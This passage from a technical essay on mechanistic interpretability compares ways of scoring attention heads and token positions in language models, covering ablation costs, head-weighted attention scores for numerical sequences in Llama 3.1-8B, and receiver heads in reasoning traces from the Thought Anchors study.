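A head may affect the decision at only a few positions, so a score for each pair of a head and a position could predict the effect of a change more precisely than one score for the whole head. The obstacle is the number of pairs, since Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and a 2,000-token prompt therefore gives 1,024 × 2,000 = 2,048,000 pairs. The table assumes one full run per unit and 0.1 seconds per run, a round figure for illustration.

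| What we change, one at a time | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each token | 2,000 | 3.3 minutes |
| Each head, at all positions | 1,024 | 1.7 minutes |
| Each pair of head and position | 2,048,000 | 57 hours |
| Each attention weight | 2,049,024,000 | 6.5 years |

The last row counts every combination of a head, a position and an earlier or identical position that it attends to.

If we store intermediate results, we need to recompute only about half the layers and half the positions on average, because a change to a head at position *t* can't affect earlier layers or earlier positions. Testing every pair then takes roughly a quarter of the time, or 14 hours. We can also skip the last layer's heads at every position but the final one, because they can't affect the next token. That removes 63,968 pairs, about 3% of the total.

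These runs would give us only the effects of single removals, which predict joint removals poorly. Fitting a surrogate with as many ablations per unit as COAR used in GPT-2 would take more than 6 million runs for this one prompt, or about a week at the same speed. Attribution patching would estimate the effects of all the pairs in three passes, and we could then test the top thousand exactly in less than two minutes. The shortlist might still miss pairs whose gradients are misleading.

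Arora and colleagues avoid testing units one at a time by learning a ranking of heads and neurons at each token position, with 5,000 training steps per task. But a score for a head at position 14 can only transfer to prompts where position 14 plays the same role, as it does in sentences built from a template but not in arbitrary documents. Splitting heads by position can also make redundancy worse, since the same head may write similar information at several neighbouring positions. The scores become more specific, but their sum does not necessarily predict the effect of a change any better.

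### Weighting attention by a head's effect

To get token scores that reflect the importance of heads, we can measure each head's effect and divide it among the tokens the head attends to. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for number sequences in which the steps repeat but the numbers don't. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 and ends much later with 444, 450. The last step is +6, and the earlier +6, from 411 to 417, was followed by a step of −8, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442.

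To measure the heads, they used a second sequence that simply repeats 100. They copied one head's output at the final position from the patterned sequence into this flat one, and measured how much the probability of 100 plus the right step increased. In the example, the target is 92. Their score for token *t* is

$$T_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_h \lambda_h^{(n)}\, a_{ht}^{(n)}\, \lVert v_{ht}^{(n)} \rVert$$

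where $\lambda_h$ is the patching effect of head *h*, $a_{ht}$ is its attention to the token from the final position, and $\lVert v_{ht} \rVert$ is the length of the value vector there. (The published formula leaves out the sum over heads, but a single score per token needs it.) A head with an effect of 0.2 that puts 0.6 of its attention on a token with a value vector of length 1 adds 0.12 to that token's score. A head with an effect of 0.01 and attention of 0.9 adds only 0.009.

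The weight of each head here comes from an intervention on that head, unlike an AT2 coefficient. A head that attends to the right token without affecting the answer therefore contributes nothing.

Over 100 sequences, the five highest-scoring tokens all had a plausible role. Two were the last two numbers, which give the latest step. Another two were the numbers that complete the earlier copy of that step and the step after it (417 and 409 in the example). The fifth was the number where the steps begin to repeat.

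A separate intervention supports one of these choices. Chowdhury and colleagues copied the internal state at one earlier position at a time from the patterned sequence into the flat one, along with the final position's queries. Only copying the state at 409, where the model can find the step of −8, had a large effect. But the copied queries already direct the model's attention, so this test would probably miss tokens that help the model choose where to look. The study also didn't run the test needed here, which is to replace each number in turn and see whether the scores predict the damage.

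The score also has a weakness in how it divides a head's effect. It uses attention and the length of the value vector but ignores the vector's direction, so a long vector gets a share even if it has nothing to do with the answer.

It is also unclear how often the model finds the pattern. Its average error over 10,000 sequences was 4.27, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number, given that the steps range from −9 to 9. For the patching experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues used sequences that the model had completed exactly right, so their results describe only how the model behaves when it succeeds.

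### Important sentences and the heads that attend to them

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied whether heads attend to the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences each.

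To measure a sentence's effect, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. When the model rewrites a sentence, it often produces nearly the same one again, which reveals little about whether the sentence matters. They therefore kept only rewrites with a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

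Here $T_i$ is the sentence that replaces $S_i$, $A'$ is the final answer without the original sentence, and $A$ is the final answer with it. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they become more different.

Sentences that make a plan or express doubt had the most influence on this measure. When Bogdan and colleagues instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect. A plan may largely determine the answer long before the model can state it, so the choice of output measure can reverse the ranking even when the units stay the same.

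They then looked for *receiver heads*, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, and measured how sharply the averages peaked. Heads with sharp peaks on one half of the problems tended to have them on the other half too (r = 0.67). The 16 heads with the sharpest peaks also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads. These 16 heads attended more to sentences that state plans, express doubt or check earlier work.

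In the resampling experiments, the attention of receiver heads had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with how much a sentence affected later ones, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank (0.22 squared). Their attention therefore gives some indication of which sentences matter, but it poorly predicts how much any one sentence does.

The standard of comparison may be part of the problem. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all heads from attending to one sentence at a time, and measured how this changed the predicted tokens in each later sentence. The results of this intervention had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those of resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Blocking attention leaves the later text in place and measures mostly direct effects, while resampling lets the model write a different continuation. If two interventions on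 the same sentences agree this weakly, we shouldn't expect a score based on attention to match either one closely.

Ablating receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than ablating random heads, so at least some of them affect the answer. A small informal follow-up tested whether removing these heads also changes which sentences matter. In solutions to one problem, planning sentences became about twice as important and calculations became less important. But the follow-up used only 12 rollouts. For an answer that the model gives half the time, the estimated frequency then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 rollouts. Planning sentences also became more important after random ablation, and removing receiver heads from another model, Qwen3 14B, had no significant effect. This is too little evidence to conclude that receiver heads give planning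 sentences their influence.
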